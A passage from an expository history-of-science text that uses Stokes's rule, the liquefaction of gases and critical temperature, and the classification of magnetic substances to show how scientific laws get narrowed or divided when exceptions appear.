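1,240/350 = 3.543 electronvolts absorbed

1,240/450 = 2.756 electronvolts emitted

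The difference is 0.787 electronvolts, or 22 per cent of the energy absorbed, and it warms the liquid.

Einstein saw that the rule could fail if one of its premises did, and he named two conditions in which he would expect exceptions. The light might be so intense that one emitted photon could get its energy from several absorbed ones. Or the exciting light might lie outside the range in which Wien's formula describes heat radiation. His argument that light comes in separate packets rested on that formula, so he did not want to rely on the argument where the formula failed.

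Finding the first exception required a laser. In 1961 Wolfgang Kaiser and Geoffrey Garrett shone red light from a ruby laser on calcium fluoride containing a little europium, and the crystal emitted blue light. Each blue photon had more energy than one red photon but less than two together.

Lommel's exceptions had a different cause. The molecules of a dye at room temperature are already vibrating, and a molecule can add some of this energy to the photon it has absorbed. The probability that heat will supply an extra energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.025 electronvolts. For the reverse of the quinine example, absorption at 450 nanometres and emission at 350, heat would have to supply about 31 times that amount. The factor is then about 3 in 100 trillion, which is too small to observe. When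 the two frequencies differ by only 0.025 electronvolts, the factor is more than a third. Exceptions to Stokes's rule are therefore common only when the absorbed and emitted frequencies are close together.

| Process | Wavelength in → out (nm) | Photon energy in → out (eV) | Where the difference goes or comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinine sulphate | 350 → 450 | 3.543 → 2.756 | 0.787 goes into heat |
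| Europium in calcium fluoride, under a ruby laser | 694 → 425 | 1.787 → 2.918 | 1.131 comes from a second photon |
| Ytterbium crystal (illustrative values) | 1,020 → 1,000 | 1.216 → 1.240 | 0.024 comes from heat in the crystal |

Conservation of energy is the wider law behind all three rows, and it covers both the cases that obey Stokes's rule and those that break it. An investigator can also use it to predict where to look for exceptions to the rule, which are in very intense light or where the emitted and absorbed frequencies are close together in a warm material.

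C. V. Raman and K. S. Krishnan found a related effect in Calcutta in 1928. When they sent light of one frequency through a liquid, most of the scattered light kept that frequency, but a little came out lower and a smaller amount came out higher. The frequency falls when a molecule takes some of the light's energy to start vibrating, and rises when a vibrating molecule gives up energy to the light. Spectroscopists call the higher-frequency light anti-Stokes lines. The name is slightly misleading, because Stokes's rule concerns light that a substance has absorbed, and here the molecule scatters the light without first absorbing it. The lines count more directly against Newton's law that a ray keeps its refrangibility. The scattering leaves no lasting glow to show that the molecule has become a new source, so it is close to the view that Stokes complained people had wrongly attributed to him,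 in which a molecule alters light in the act of reflecting it.

In 1929 Peter Pringsheim proposed that a material should get colder if it emits slightly more energy per photon than it absorbs and turns very little of the absorbed energy into heat. Sergei Vavilov objected that this would break the second law of thermodynamics by turning heat entirely into light. Lev Landau answered in 1946 that the light carries away at least as much disorder as the material loses, because the incoming beam is orderly while the fluorescence leaves in every direction and over a range of frequencies.

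Richard Epstein and colleagues first cooled a solid this way in 1995, lowering the temperature of glass that contained ytterbium by a fraction of a degree. By 2016 a group in New Mexico had used a laser to cool an ytterbium-doped crystal from room temperature to about 91 kelvin, or −182 °C. Cooling gets harder as the crystal gets colder, because it has less heat to add to each photon, and its fluorescence comes closer to obeying Stokes's rule.

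## How a limiting temperature explained the gases that would not liquefy

At ordinary atmospheric pressure, oxygen liquefies just below −182 °C. The coldest bath Michael Faraday could make at the Royal Institution in 1845 was about −110 °C. When he compressed oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen in it, all three stayed gases. Chemists called such substances permanent gases because they believed nothing could liquefy them. Others held that enough pressure would liquefy any gas. Both generalisations were false because they left out temperature.

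### Faraday's first liquefactions

Hardin's *The Rise and Development of the Liquefaction of Gases* (1899) traces the belief in permanent gases to J. B. van Helmont, the Flemish chemist who introduced the word "gas". He distinguished gases from vapours because he thought only vapours could condense. In 1731 the Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave concluded that neither the most intense cold nor the greatest compression could make air solid. But early in the nineteenth century John Dalton wrote that cold and strong pressure together would almost certainly liquefy every gas.

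Faraday liquefied chlorine in 1823 more or less by accident, while heating a solid compound of chlorine and water in a sealed glass tube. The chlorine gas had no room to expand, so its own pressure condensed it into an oily yellow liquid. Faraday explains in *On the condensation of several gases into liquids* (1823) that Humphry Davy then asked him to try other gases. Faraday sealed the ingredients for each gas into a bent tube, warmed one end and kept the other cool. Several tubes exploded, but he obtained liquid carbon dioxide at 36 atmospheres and 0 °C, ammonia at about 6.5 atmospheres and 10 °C, and nitrous oxide at about 50 atmospheres and 7 °C.

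Faraday had liquefied eight gases and Davy one, using pressure with little or no cooling. All nine can be liquid at room temperature, though carbon dioxide only barely. Nobody could have known in 1823 that they shared this property, so the results looked like good evidence that pressure was what mattered. Hydrogen and oxygen cannot be liquid at room temperature, and Faraday failed to liquefy them that year.

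Some experimenters responded by applying higher pressures. Jacob Perkins reported in 1823 that air formed drops at 1,000 atmospheres, and that the liquid remained after he removed the pressure. Hardin thinks the liquid was water from damp air, which would explain why it didn't evaporate when the pressure was removed. In 1828 Jean-Daniel Colladon compressed air to 400 atmospheres at −30 °C and produced no liquid.

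### More cold, then more pressure

When Faraday returned to the subject, he hoped that cold would liquefy the gases. *On the Liquefaction and Solidification of Bodies Generally Existing as Gases* (1845) describes his bath of ether and solid carbon dioxide, which measured −77 °C in the open air. He placed it under the receiver of an air pump and drew off the vapour, so that the bath evaporated faster and cooled to −110 °C. He thought the true figure might be about three degrees lower, because his alcohol thermometer lagged behind the falling temperature. Two pumps in series forced each gas into a glass tube whose bend dipped into the bath.

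This added six substances to the list of liquefied gases, among them ethylene, then called olefiant gas. Faraday wrote to Jean-Baptiste-André Dumas on 14 December 1844 that the cold had produced many results that pressure never could have given. Whewell thought it reasonable by then to suspect that every substance could exist as a solid, a liquid and a gas.

Six gases still showed no sign of liquefying in the coldest bath: hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, nitric oxide, carbon monoxide and coal gas. Faraday had compressed them to between 27 and 50 atmospheres, but leaks stopped him from going higher. Hydrogen leaked most easily, escaping at 27 atmospheres from an apparatus that held nitrogen at nearly twice that pressure.

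Insufficient pressure could still explain the failures. Johann Natterer, in Vienna, raised the pressure to 2,790 atmospheres, more than fifty times what oxygen needs at a suitable temperature, without obtaining a liquid. In 1861 Thomas Andrews, a chemist in Belfast, combined high pressure with a cold bath like Faraday's and compressed five of the unliquefied gases to less than 1/500 of their ordinary volume, but he saw no liquid either.

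### Liquids heated in sealed tubes

A clue had been in print since 1822, when the French engineer Charles Cagniard de la Tour described heating ether, alcohol and water in strong, sealed glass tubes with some empty space inside. At a high enough temperature the liquid disappeared, even though the tube held only two to four times the liquid's original volume. Ether disappeared at a little under 200 °C and about 37 atmospheres.

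Cagniard de la Tour then repeated the test on ether with half as much liquid in the same tube. The liquid disappeared at about the same temperature, although the pressures along the way differed. Hardin sees this as an early sign that a substance cannot be liquid above a certain temperature, whatever the pressure.

Faraday admired the experiment so much that he wanted a word for the change. He told William Whewell in a letter of 14 November 1844 that he had constantly regretted the lack of one. He settled for "the Cagniard de la Tour state", and Whewell tentatively suggested "Tourian" in print.

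In the 1845 paper Faraday reasoned that if heated ether stops being a liquid at some temperature, a gas already above its own limiting temperature probably can't be liquefied by any pressure, "except perhaps one exceedingly great". He thought −110 °C was probably above that temperature for hydrogen, and perhaps for nitrogen and oxygen.

Faraday estimated the point for carbon dioxide from measurements by the French chemist Thilorier, which showed that at 30 °C the liquid was only a little more than twice as dense as the vapour above it. Since the liquid was getting lighter and the vapour heavier as the temperature rose, a few more degrees should make their densities equal. Faraday guessed about 90 °F, or 32 °C, which was about one degree Celsius too high. His reasoning resembles the inference that water's behaviour will reverse a few degrees above freezing because its rate of expansion shrinks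 as it cools. In both cases a measured quantity was approaching zero before the law failed.

### Andrews's measurements on carbon dioxide

*On the Continuity of the Gaseous and Liquid States of Matter* (1869) describes how Andrews measured the volume of carbon dioxide under pressure. He sealed the dry gas above mercury in a fine glass tube and fixed the tube into a strong copper vessel full of water. Turning a steel screw into the water could raise the pressure to 400 atmospheres. A second tube, containing air, served as a pressure gauge, so his pressures are approximate. A stream of water kept the carbon dioxide at a steady temperature while he read its volume.

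| Temperature (°C) | What Andrews saw as he raised the pressure |
|---|---|
| 13.1 | Liquid began to form at 48.9 atmospheres, and the volume fell to less than a fifth while the pressure rose by little more than one atmosphere |
| 21.5 | The same happened at about 60 atmospheres, but the volume fell only to about a quarter |
| 31.1 | The volume fell by nearly half between 73 and 75 atmospheres, with no visible liquid |
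| 35.5 | The volume halved more slowly, between 76 and 87 atmospheres, again with no visible liquid |
| 48.1 | The sudden fall had almost gone, and the curve was closer to that of an ideal gas |

At 13.1 °C the pressure should have stayed constant while the gas condensed. It rose slightly, and Andrews attributed the rise to a trace of air, about one part in 500, that he had never managed to remove.

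Thomas Andrews found that below 30.92 °C, a figure he obtained in three trials, he could fill half a tube with liquid carbon dioxide and half with gas, with a clear surface between them. Above that temperature, no pressure he applied produced a surface. Physicists call this limit the critical temperature, the highest at which a substance can exist as liquid and vapour with a boundary between them. The modern value for carbon dioxide is 30.98 °C (304.1 K).

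Andrews also turned carbon dioxide from a gas into a liquid without any condensation. He compressed it to 150 atmospheres at 50 °C, then let it cool to room temperature under that pressure. No surface formed, and the volume never changed abruptly. He says nobody would have suspected that it was now a liquid if it had not boiled when he released the pressure. He thought there was no more reason to call carbon dioxide a gas than a liquid at 35 °C and 108 atmospheres. In *The Art of Scientific Discovery* (1878), Gore lists the sharp division between gases and liquids among the classifications that discovery had broken down.

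The wording of the law depends on what "liquefy" means. If it meant only "reach the density of a liquid", pressure alone could liquefy a substance above its critical temperature. But pressure cannot make the substance separate into two parts of different density at those temperatures. Andrews therefore proposed to call a gas below its critical temperature a vapour, so that a true gas would be one that pressure cannot turn into a visible liquid. Under his definition, it is true by convention that pressure cannot liquefy a true gas. He still had to find out by experiment that each substance has a critical temperature, and that it is near 31 °C for carbon dioxide.

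Andrews tested carbon dioxide and five other substances, then generalised his findings to everything that can be both gas and liquid. *Referee's report by Thomas Graham, on the Bakerian Lecture* recommended publication but judged the results not yet conclusive. Some physicists continued to doubt them. In 1883 Jules Jamin argued that pressure liquefies a gas at any temperature, and that we fail to see the liquid above the critical point because it has the same density as the surrounding gas. James Hannay had already done an experiment that counts against this. He let a small bubble of nitrogen rise into a fluid near its critical point. The bubble kept a distinct surface below the critical temperature, as a bubble in a liquid does, but above that temperature the nitrogen spread at once through the whole space.

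### Van der Waals's equation

In his doctoral thesis of 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes Diderik van der Waals explained why there should be a critical temperature at all. An ideal gas obeys pV = RT, where p is the pressure, V the volume of a fixed quantity of gas, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. This treats the molecules as points that do not attract one another. Van der Waals corrected both assumptions:

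(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constant a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another, and b allows for the space they take up. To see what happens as someone compresses the gas at a fixed temperature, rearrange the equation for the pressure:

p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

When T is high, the first term dominates and the pressure rises steadily as the volume shrinks. Each pressure corresponds to one volume, so the substance has one density throughout. When T is low, the attraction bends the curve, and over a range of pressures each pressure corresponds to three volumes. The largest is the volume of the vapour and the smallest that of the liquid, while a substance at the middle volume would be unstable. Vapour and liquid can therefore coexist at the same pressure.

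As the temperature rises, the three volumes draw together. At the critical temperature they merge, and the curve has a single point where it is level and its slope is neither rising nor falling. Both the first and second derivatives of p with respect to V are zero there:

RT/(V − b)² = 2a/V³

RT/(V − b)³ = 3a/V⁴

Dividing the first equation by the second gives V − b = 2V/3, so V = 3b. Putting this back into the first gives RT = 2a(2b)²/(3b)³, and therefore:

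T = 8a/(27Rb)

Strong attraction between the molecules raises the critical temperature. Here is the calculation for three gases, with R = 0.08314 in the same units.

| Gas | a (bar·litre²/mol²) | b (litre/mol) | 8a/(27Rb) in kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.640 | 0.04267 | 304 |
| Nitrogen | 1.370 | 0.0387 | 126 |
| Hydrogen | 0.2476 | 0.02661 | 33 |

The calculated critical temperatures agree very well with the measured ones, but this does not test the theory. The values of a and b in modern tables are usually derived from the measured critical temperature and pressure, so using them to calculate the critical temperature only gives back the measured value.

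Van der Waals's own figures do provide a test, because he took a and b for carbon dioxide from measurements of how the gas compresses. Hardin gives them as a = 0.00874 and b = 0.0023, in units that make R equal to 1.00646/273, or 0.003687. The critical temperature is then:

8 × 0.00874 / (27 × 0.003687 × 0.0023) = 305 kelvin

Van der Waals's equation gives a critical temperature for carbon dioxide of about 32 °C, close to the 30.9 °C that Andrews measured. It is less accurate for the critical pressure, a/(27b²), giving 61 atmospheres when the true figure is about 73. Though approximate, the equation is good enough to show that the same attractions that make a gas depart slightly from the ideal law also determine the temperature above which it cannot condense.

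### Faraday's failures reconsidered

With modern critical temperatures we can check how far Faraday's coldest bath, at −110 °C, was from success.

| Gas | Faraday's highest pressure in that bath (atm) | Critical temperature (°C) | The bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 27 | −240 | 130 degrees too warm |
| Nitrogen | 50 | −147 | 37 degrees too warm |
| Carbon monoxide | 40 | −140 | 30 degrees too warm |
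| Oxygen | 27 | −119 | 9 degrees too warm |
| Nitric oxide | 50 | −93 | 17 degrees below the limit |
| Coal gas | 32 | No single value | Below the limit for methane, one of its main ingredients |

The critical temperature fully explains the first four failures. Oxygen came close to its critical temperature, and closer still if the bath was colder than the thermometer showed. But even with a slightly colder bath, Faraday would have needed nearly twice the pressure to liquefy it. On another occasion he compressed oxygen to 58.5 atmospheres, but only at −96 °C.

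The limiting temperature does not explain why nitric oxide failed to liquefy. At −110 °C this gas should condense at about 30 atmospheres, and Faraday reports reaching 50. Perhaps the gas in the tube was warmer than the bath, or the bath, which he could keep in good order for only a quarter of an hour, had warmed up by the time the pressure reached its highest value. At −96 °C, 50 atmospheres would not have been enough. Faraday's paper does not show whether either of these things happened.

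Coal gas failed to liquefy for another reason. Methane condenses at −110 °C if its own pressure reaches about 18 atmospheres. But in a mixture that is, say, one-third methane, the methane's share of a total pressure of 32 atmospheres is only about 11. The rest comes mostly from hydrogen, which doesn't help the methane condense. A gas must be below its critical temperature to liquefy, but Faraday's coal gas shows that this isn't sufficient.

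### Liquid oxygen, hydrogen and helium

Once experimenters knew they had to get below a certain temperature, they concentrated on cooling. Merz (1906) recounts that Louis Cailletet in France and Raoul Pictet in Geneva independently liquefied several of the permanent gases in 1877, notably oxygen and nitrogen. Cailletet compressed oxygen to about 300 atmospheres at −29 °C and then suddenly released the pressure. The oxygen cooled because it did work as it expanded against the outside pressure, and he saw a mist of droplets. If oxygen behaved as an ideal gas, expanding from 300 atmospheres to one would cool it from 244 K to about 48 K, far below its critical temperature of 155 K. Pictet cooled in stages, using evaporating sulphur dioxide to liquefy carbon dioxide, and evaporating carbon dioxide to cool the oxygen.

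In 1883, in Kraków, Zygmunt Wróblewski and Karol Olszewski collected liquid oxygen in a tube and watched it boil, which let them study it more easily than a mist that vanished in a moment. They cooled the oxygen to about −136 °C with ethylene, which Faraday had liquefied in 1845, by boiling the ethylene under reduced pressure. Nitrogen stayed a gas in the same bath, even under high pressure. When they let the pressure fall, the expansion cooled the nitrogen further and it liquefied. This would have baffled anyone who believed that liquefying a gas only required more pressure. Olszewski later used a bath at −150 °C, in which the gases he was studying liquefied easily at no more than 50 atmospheres.

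Hydrogen was harder to liquefy, partly because of another limiting temperature. By the 1890s engineers were liquefying air by letting it escape continuously through a nozzle, which cools it slightly, and using the cooled air to chill the incoming air. Hydrogen cools in this way only if it starts below about 200 kelvin, and at room temperature it gets warmer instead. Van der Waals's equation gives this limit as 2a/(Rb), or 27/4 times the critical temperature. For hydrogen that is 224 kelvin, which is roughly right. James Dewar first cooled compressed hydrogen to about −205 °C with liquid air, and in 1898 he collected liquid hydrogen at the Royal Institution, where Faraday had failed to liquefy it. In July 1908 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, in Leiden, used liquid hydrogen in the same way to liquefy helium, the last of the so-called permanent gases.

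### Boyle's law fails gradually

Boyle's law, which Robert Boyle published in 1662, holds that the volume of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its pressure. It too has limits. Merz says that the gas laws are accurate only within a fairly narrow range of temperature and pressure. But no single pressure marks the end of that range.

Henri Victor Regnault made the most careful measurements of deviations from Boyle's law in the 1840s. Andrews quotes his result for air. At 20 atmospheres, the pressure calculated from the volume by Boyle's law is wrong by a little more than a quarter of an atmosphere, or about 1.3 per cent. Natterer's experiments put the error at about one atmosphere at 107 atmospheres, or slightly less than one per cent. Andrews thought these figures too scanty to correct his gauge. Still, van der Waals's equation explains how the percentage error could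 shrink as the pressure grows. Attraction between molecules makes the gas easier to compress than Boyle's law predicts, while the space they occupy makes it harder. Attraction has the larger effect at first, but the size of the molecules matters more at high pressure. At a pressure in between, the two effects cancel and pV returns to its original value.

Boyle's law fails at much lower pressures for a gas that is close to condensing. Just before it began to liquefy at 13 °C and 49 atmospheres, Andrews's carbon dioxide took up little more than three-fifths of the volume the law predicts. The equation gives a deviation at this temperature of about half of one per cent at one atmosphere and 5 per cent at ten. As with any law with a stated error, the usable range depends on how much error the user can accept. The limit here is roughly two atmospheres for an error of 1 per cent and about ten for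 5 per cent.

The critical temperature does not depend on the observer's purpose or the precision they want. Enough pressure gives carbon dioxide a liquid surface at 30 °C, but no amount of pressure does so at 32 °C. Yet liquid and vapour gradually become more alike as the temperature rises towards the critical temperature, and for a few degrees above it a small increase in pressure still shrinks the gas a great deal. An observer who measured only volumes, and did not look for a surface, could easily have placed the critical temperature too high.

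### A condition in place of a list

The law that pressure liquefies any gas now has to be narrowed to say that sufficient pressure liquefies a pure gas below its critical temperature. It also needs a lower temperature limit. Faraday found that solid carbon dioxide melts at about −57 °C, where its vapour has a pressure of 5.33 atmospheres. Below that temperature, compressing the gas turns it directly into a solid. The law therefore holds for carbon dioxide between about −57 and 31 °C. Above the upper limit, high enough pressure can still solidify a gas. Hydrogen at room temperature becomes solid at around 55,000 atmospheres, about twenty times the pressure Natterer achieved.

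Gore points out that an investigator who meets exceptions to a law can either add them to the law or, if possible, state the condition that determines the result in every case. In 1845 a chemist could have written that pressure liquefies all gases except hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, nitric oxide, carbon monoxide and coal gas. This agreed with every experiment done by then. Jevons would have called these six gases limiting exceptions and confined the law to the others.

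The list sorts gases by name, but whether a gas can be liquefied depends on its temperature. No pressure will liquefy carbon dioxide at 32 °C, though it is not on the list, and oxygen, which is on the list, liquefies at −120 °C under about 50 atmospheres. The list also doesn't show an experimenter what to change, so the natural response was to apply more pressure, as Natterer did. A limiting condition identifies both the variable that matters and the value at which the outcome changes, so it applies to every gas on both sides of the limit.

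No pressure will liquefy a gas above its critical temperature, so a single number in a table covers every pressure at every higher temperature. The table is still partly a list, since the restricted law is of no practical use for a gas until someone supplies its critical temperature, but one careful series of measurements is enough to determine it. The measurements need not involve any liquid, because van der Waals's theory connects the critical temperature with the way the gas compresses while it is still far from condensing.

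Helium was not isolated on earth until 1895, so no list from Faraday's time included it. Dewar tried to liquefy it and failed. Before Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied any helium, he measured how the gas compresses at the temperatures he could reach with liquid hydrogen. From those measurements he estimated a critical temperature of about 5 kelvin, close to the modern value of 5.2 kelvin, so he knew roughly how much colder he had to make the gas.

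## How the class of magnetic substances was divided

Chemists could keep a single law for all gases by adding a limiting temperature to it. Scientists needed a different method, called division, to correct the old belief that magnets attract a few metals and have no effect on anything else. They had to replace one law about the whole class with separate laws about its parts.

At the start of the nineteenth century, most people thought that only iron, nickel, cobalt and perhaps a few other metals responded to a magnet. Some held that every substance was magnetic in the same way as iron, only more weakly. Neither view allowed for a magnet repelling an unmagnetised body, but Anton Brugmans, a Dutch natural philosopher, had seen one repel bismuth in 1778. In the late 1820s Le Baillif, in Paris, found that bismuth and antimony repelled a magnetic needle. Antoine Becquerel, Edmond's father, noticed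 in 1827 that a wooden needle could settle across the line between a magnet's poles, and attributed this to a weak form of iron's magnetism.

Nobody followed up these reports by testing a wide range of other substances. Michael Faraday only vaguely remembered the work on bismuth when he began his own experiments, and a colleague gave him the reference just before his paper went to press. He was astonished that the observation had remained "so long without further results".

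### Heavy glass, beef and bismuth

Faraday describes in *Experimental Researches in Electricity* how, late in 1845, he hung a two-inch bar of "heavy glass", which contains lead and boron, between the poles of a powerful electromagnet. The glass swung until it lay across the line between the poles, whereas an iron bar would have swung into line with them. When he hung the glass near one pole, it also moved away, whichever pole he used.

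A cube of the same glass did not turn, but it too moved away. Faraday concluded that every particle of the glass tends to move from where the magnetic force is stronger to where it is weaker. A long bar turns crosswise because this takes its ends out of the strongest region.

Faraday then tried more than fifty other substances, including water, sugar, wood, ivory, beef, blood, apple and bread, and the magnet repelled them all. He remarked that a man, if suspended delicately enough, would also turn crosswise. Of everything he tried, bismuth responded most strongly. He called the substances that a magnet repels diamagnetic. In 1850 he adopted Whewell's word "paramagnetic" for those that a magnet attracts, and physicists now use it mainly for substances attracted much more weakly than iron.

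Traces of iron made metals difficult to classify. Lead usually seemed magnetic, but a sample that Faraday prepared from carefully purified lead nitrate did not. When a metal's class was in doubt, he also tested its compounds, which he expected to belong to the same class as the metal. In the next paper of the *Experimental Researches* he used this test to add titanium, manganese, cerium and chromium to the magnetic metals. But the test has exceptions. Faraday himself had found that the magnet repelled yellow prussiate of potash, although this salt contains iron.

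Whewell credited Faraday with separating the two classes, which Becquerel had not done. By then Faraday had found no pure solid or liquid that was completely unaffected by a magnet. Almost all matter responded, and most of it responded in the opposite way to iron.

### Less magnetic than the surroundings

Another possible explanation for the repulsion was that a magnet attracts all substances to different degrees, and bismuth moves away only because the magnet attracts the surrounding air more strongly. Similarly, a bubble rises through water although air has weight, because the water around it is heavier. On this explanation, there would be one class of magnetic substances, with bismuth at the weak end.

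Faraday took this seriously because he had produced the effect himself. He made three solutions of iron sulphate, with strengths in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, and sealed some of each in a glass tube. In air, all three tubes pointed along the line between the poles, as iron does. The tube of medium strength turned crosswise in the strongest solution, stayed wherever he put it in a solution of its own strength, and pointed along the line again in the weakest. Near a single pole, a tube moved away whenever the liquid around it was stronger than the liquid inside, and Faraday says this looked exactly like the repulsion of bismuth in air.

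A formula shows why. The magnetic susceptibility χ of a material is the magnetisation it acquires divided by the strength of the magnetising field. It is positive for materials that a magnet attracts in a vacuum and negative for those it repels. A small, weakly magnetic body of volume V and susceptibility χ₁, in a medium of susceptibility χ₂, feels a force along the direction x of:

F = (χ₁ − χ₂) × (V/2μ₀) × d(B²)/dx

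Here B is the magnetic field and μ₀ is a constant. The force depends only on the difference between the two susceptibilities, so adding the same number to every susceptibility would not change anything Faraday could observe with his tubes. Experiments of this kind can rank substances by susceptibility but cannot establish where zero falls in the ranking.

Faraday next hung heavy glass and bismuth in a jar and pumped out as much air as he could, and they behaved exactly as before. If the air had been pushing them aside, thinning it should have weakened the effect. Keeping a single class now meant supposing that empty space is magnetic, and to the same degree as air. Faraday thought this "a great additional assumption", and for the present he preferred two classes. He conceded that the choice made no difference to how any two solids or liquids would behave towards each other.

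Part of Faraday's evidence was wrong. He had concluded that all gases are magnetically equivalent to a vacuum, but by 1850 he had found that magnets attract oxygen, which makes air slightly paramagnetic. By modern figures, removing the air weakens the repulsion of water by about 4 per cent and that of bismuth by about 0.2 per cent, too little to notice in a swinging bar. His conclusion that the repulsion is not merely an effect of the surrounding air still holds, because nearly all of the repulsion remains without the air. A determined opponent could still have put the zero of the scale at bismuth and called empty space magnetic.

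### Curie's measurements

Heating experiments provided better evidence. Faraday had once suggested that all metals would become magnetic like iron if they were cold enough. He withdrew the idea in 1845, after heating iron until an ordinary magnet no longer affected it. His electromagnet still weakly attracted the hot iron, whereas it repelled bismuth and tin. He saw no change in the magnetism of an iron salt solution when he heated it.

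Pierre Curie measured what Faraday had judged by eye. In 1895 he published the results of heating many substances in a non-uniform field and measuring the force on them. For oxygen and several other paramagnetic substances, susceptibility was inversely proportional to the absolute temperature T, a relation now known as Curie's law:

χ = C/T

C is a constant for each substance. Between 20 and 100 °C such a substance loses about a fifth of its susceptibility, a drop Faraday could easily have missed. The susceptibility of most diamagnetic substances hardly changed with temperature. Bismuth's diamagnetism, however, weakened steadily as it warmed and dropped sharply when it melted.

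The table gives modern susceptibilities at room temperature, for equal volumes.

| Substance | Susceptibility (millionths) | Effect of heating |
|---|---|---|
| Bismuth | −166 | Weakens, then drops sharply on melting |
| Copper | −9.6 | Very little |
| Water | −9.0 | Very little |
| Vacuum | 0 | None |
| Oxygen at one atmosphere | +1.8 | Falls as 1/T for each molecule |
| Platinum | +280 | Falls slowly |
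| Soft iron | Hundreds of millions or more | Collapses near 770 °C |

Curie's law gives a reason for setting the susceptibility of empty space to zero. If we add a constant c to every susceptibility, the simple formula for oxygen, C/T, becomes C/T + c, which is no longer inversely proportional to temperature. Wherever we put the zero, oxygen's susceptibility still changes with temperature and water's does not.

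Paul Langevin explained the difference in 1905. He supposed that each paramagnetic molecule is a small permanent magnet of moment m. Its energy in a field B, when it points at an angle θ to the field, is −mB cos θ. Heat keeps turning the molecules in all directions, but those with lower energy are slightly more common. When mB is much smaller than kT, the probability of each direction is proportional to:

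1 + (mB/kT) cos θ

The average of cos²θ over all directions is 1/3, so the average of cos θ is mB/3kT. With n molecules in each cubic metre, the susceptibility is therefore:

χ = μ₀nm²/(3kT)

This formula is Curie's law, and it also gives the value of C. Quantum theory later gave m for an oxygen molecule as √8 Bohr magnetons, because the molecule has two unpaired electrons (the Bohr magneton is roughly the magnetic moment of one electron). At 20 °C and one atmosphere, the formula gives a susceptibility of 1.8 millionths, which agrees with measurement.

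Diamagnetism does not require atoms to be permanent magnets. A magnetic field alters the motion of the electrons in any atom in a way that opposes the field, whichever way the atom is facing, so there is no alignment for heat to disturb. Every substance responds like this, although a proper calculation needs quantum theory. Paramagnetic substances also have a second, stronger response.

The lasting division is therefore between two effects, and Faraday's two lists only sort substances by which effect is stronger. He had balanced the two in a solution of iron sulphate that was neither attracted nor repelled in air. Ten cubic inches of water needed more than 48.6 grains of the crystals to reach this balance, and he was astonished that water could counteract so much iron. Modern values put the balance at about 47 grains, or one iron atom to some 800 molecules of water. Warming this solution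 from 20 to 80 °C would weaken the iron's contribution by 17 per cent and leave the water's almost unchanged. The magnet would then begin to repel the solution, so its class would change even though its composition had not.

Curie's law, that magnetic susceptibility is inversely proportional to absolute temperature, had to be narrowed. It holds only where separate atoms or molecules have magnetic moments of their own and hardly influence one another. In platinum and many other metals, the electrons that carry electric current produce a weak paramagnetism that varies little with temperature, as Wolfgang Pauli explained in 1927.

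### Gore's rule about the packing of atoms

In 1878 George Gore reported that when the elements are listed by the number of atoms in a given volume, the most closely packed are nearly always the most paramagnetic, and the most loosely packed the most diamagnetic. He knew of two exceptions, copper and zinc.

Modern densities show how serious the exceptions are to the rule that substances with more atoms in a given volume are magnetic. Iron and copper both have about 85 atoms per cubic nanometre, yet iron is strongly magnetic and copper is diamagnetic. Zinc and platinum both have about 66, but only platinum is paramagnetic. Diamond has 176, about twice as many as iron, yet it is diamagnetic. Sodium has only 25, but pure sodium is weakly paramagnetic. Faraday had classed it as diamagnetic, so one apparent success of the rule would have come from a mistaken observation.

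The rule worked as well as it did because both properties depend partly on the same electrons. In the metals from titanium to nickel, an inner group of electrons, the d shell, is only partly full. These electrons help bind the atoms closely together and can also give them magnetic moments. Copper and zinc, which come immediately after nickel in the periodic table, have full d shells, so the moments cancel, but their atoms are still fairly close together. Anyone who knew this would have expected the rule to fail at just these two metals.

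Faraday's division could also have turned out to be little more than a pair of names. In 1845, calling a substance diamagnetic meant that a magnet repelled it, which was how Faraday had sorted it. Curie's measurements connected the classes with temperature, which had played no part in the sorting, so an investigator who had tested a salt at one temperature could predict its behaviour at another. Langevin's theory then explained why the two effects differ and why a substance can show both. Gore's rule also linked magnetism to a second property, but it offered no reason for the link and no way to tell which element would be the next exception.

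### Iron, nickel oxide and the lodestone

Iron obeys neither of the two laws Curie found for weakly magnetic substances until it is very hot. Near 770 °C, now known as its Curie temperature, it loses its strong magnetism and becomes paramagnetic. Curie noticed that iron near this temperature resembles a gas near its critical temperature, with magnetisation in place of density and magnetic field in place of pressure. Faraday had already found that nickel loses its strong magnetism gradually enough for him to hold the metal at intermediate strengths.

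Pierre Weiss proposed in 1907 that the atomic magnets in iron act on one another strongly enough to line up without an outside field. Physicists call materials in this state ferromagnets. Above the Curie temperature, T꜀, heat overcomes the alignment, and the susceptibility is roughly C/(T − T꜀), where C is a constant. The same iron wire can be ferromagnetic at 700 °C and paramagnetic at 800 °C, so the classes describe states of matter rather than elements.

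Faraday expected manganese to become powerfully magnetic if cooled enough. It doesn't, because neighbouring atomic magnets can also line up in opposite directions and cancel. Louis Néel worked out the theory of such materials, now called antiferromagnets, in the 1930s. Manganese is antiferromagnetic below about −178 °C. Nickel oxide, which Faraday found feebly magnetic both hot and cold, is antiferromagnetic below about 250 °C.

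An antiferromagnet barely responds to a magnet, so the evidence for the new class had to come from inside the crystal. In 1949 Clifford Shull and Samuel Smart scattered neutrons, which are small magnets, from manganese oxide. When the oxide was cold, they found extra reflections from a magnetic pattern that repeated at twice the distance of the atomic pattern.

Néel divided the class again in 1948. In some materials the opposing moments are unequal, so they cancel only in part, and he called these ferrimagnets. The lodestone, the natural magnet known since antiquity, consists of one of them, magnetite. For every four oxygen atoms, magnetite has one iron atom with a moment of 5 Bohr magnetons pointing one way, and two with moments of 5 and 4 pointing the other. The total is:

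5 + 4 − 5 = 4

The measured value is about 4.1. If all three moments pointed the same way, as in a ferromagnet, it would be 14.

### Altermagnets

An electron's spin makes it a small magnet and can point up or down. In a ferromagnet, electrons with up and down spins have different energies. Physicists generally expected them to have the same energies in a simple antiferromagnet, because the opposing magnetic moments balance. *Altermagnetism* (Šmejkal, Sinova and Jungwirth, 2021) argued that some materials with no overall magnetisation also have different energies for the two spins, and that these materials form a third class.

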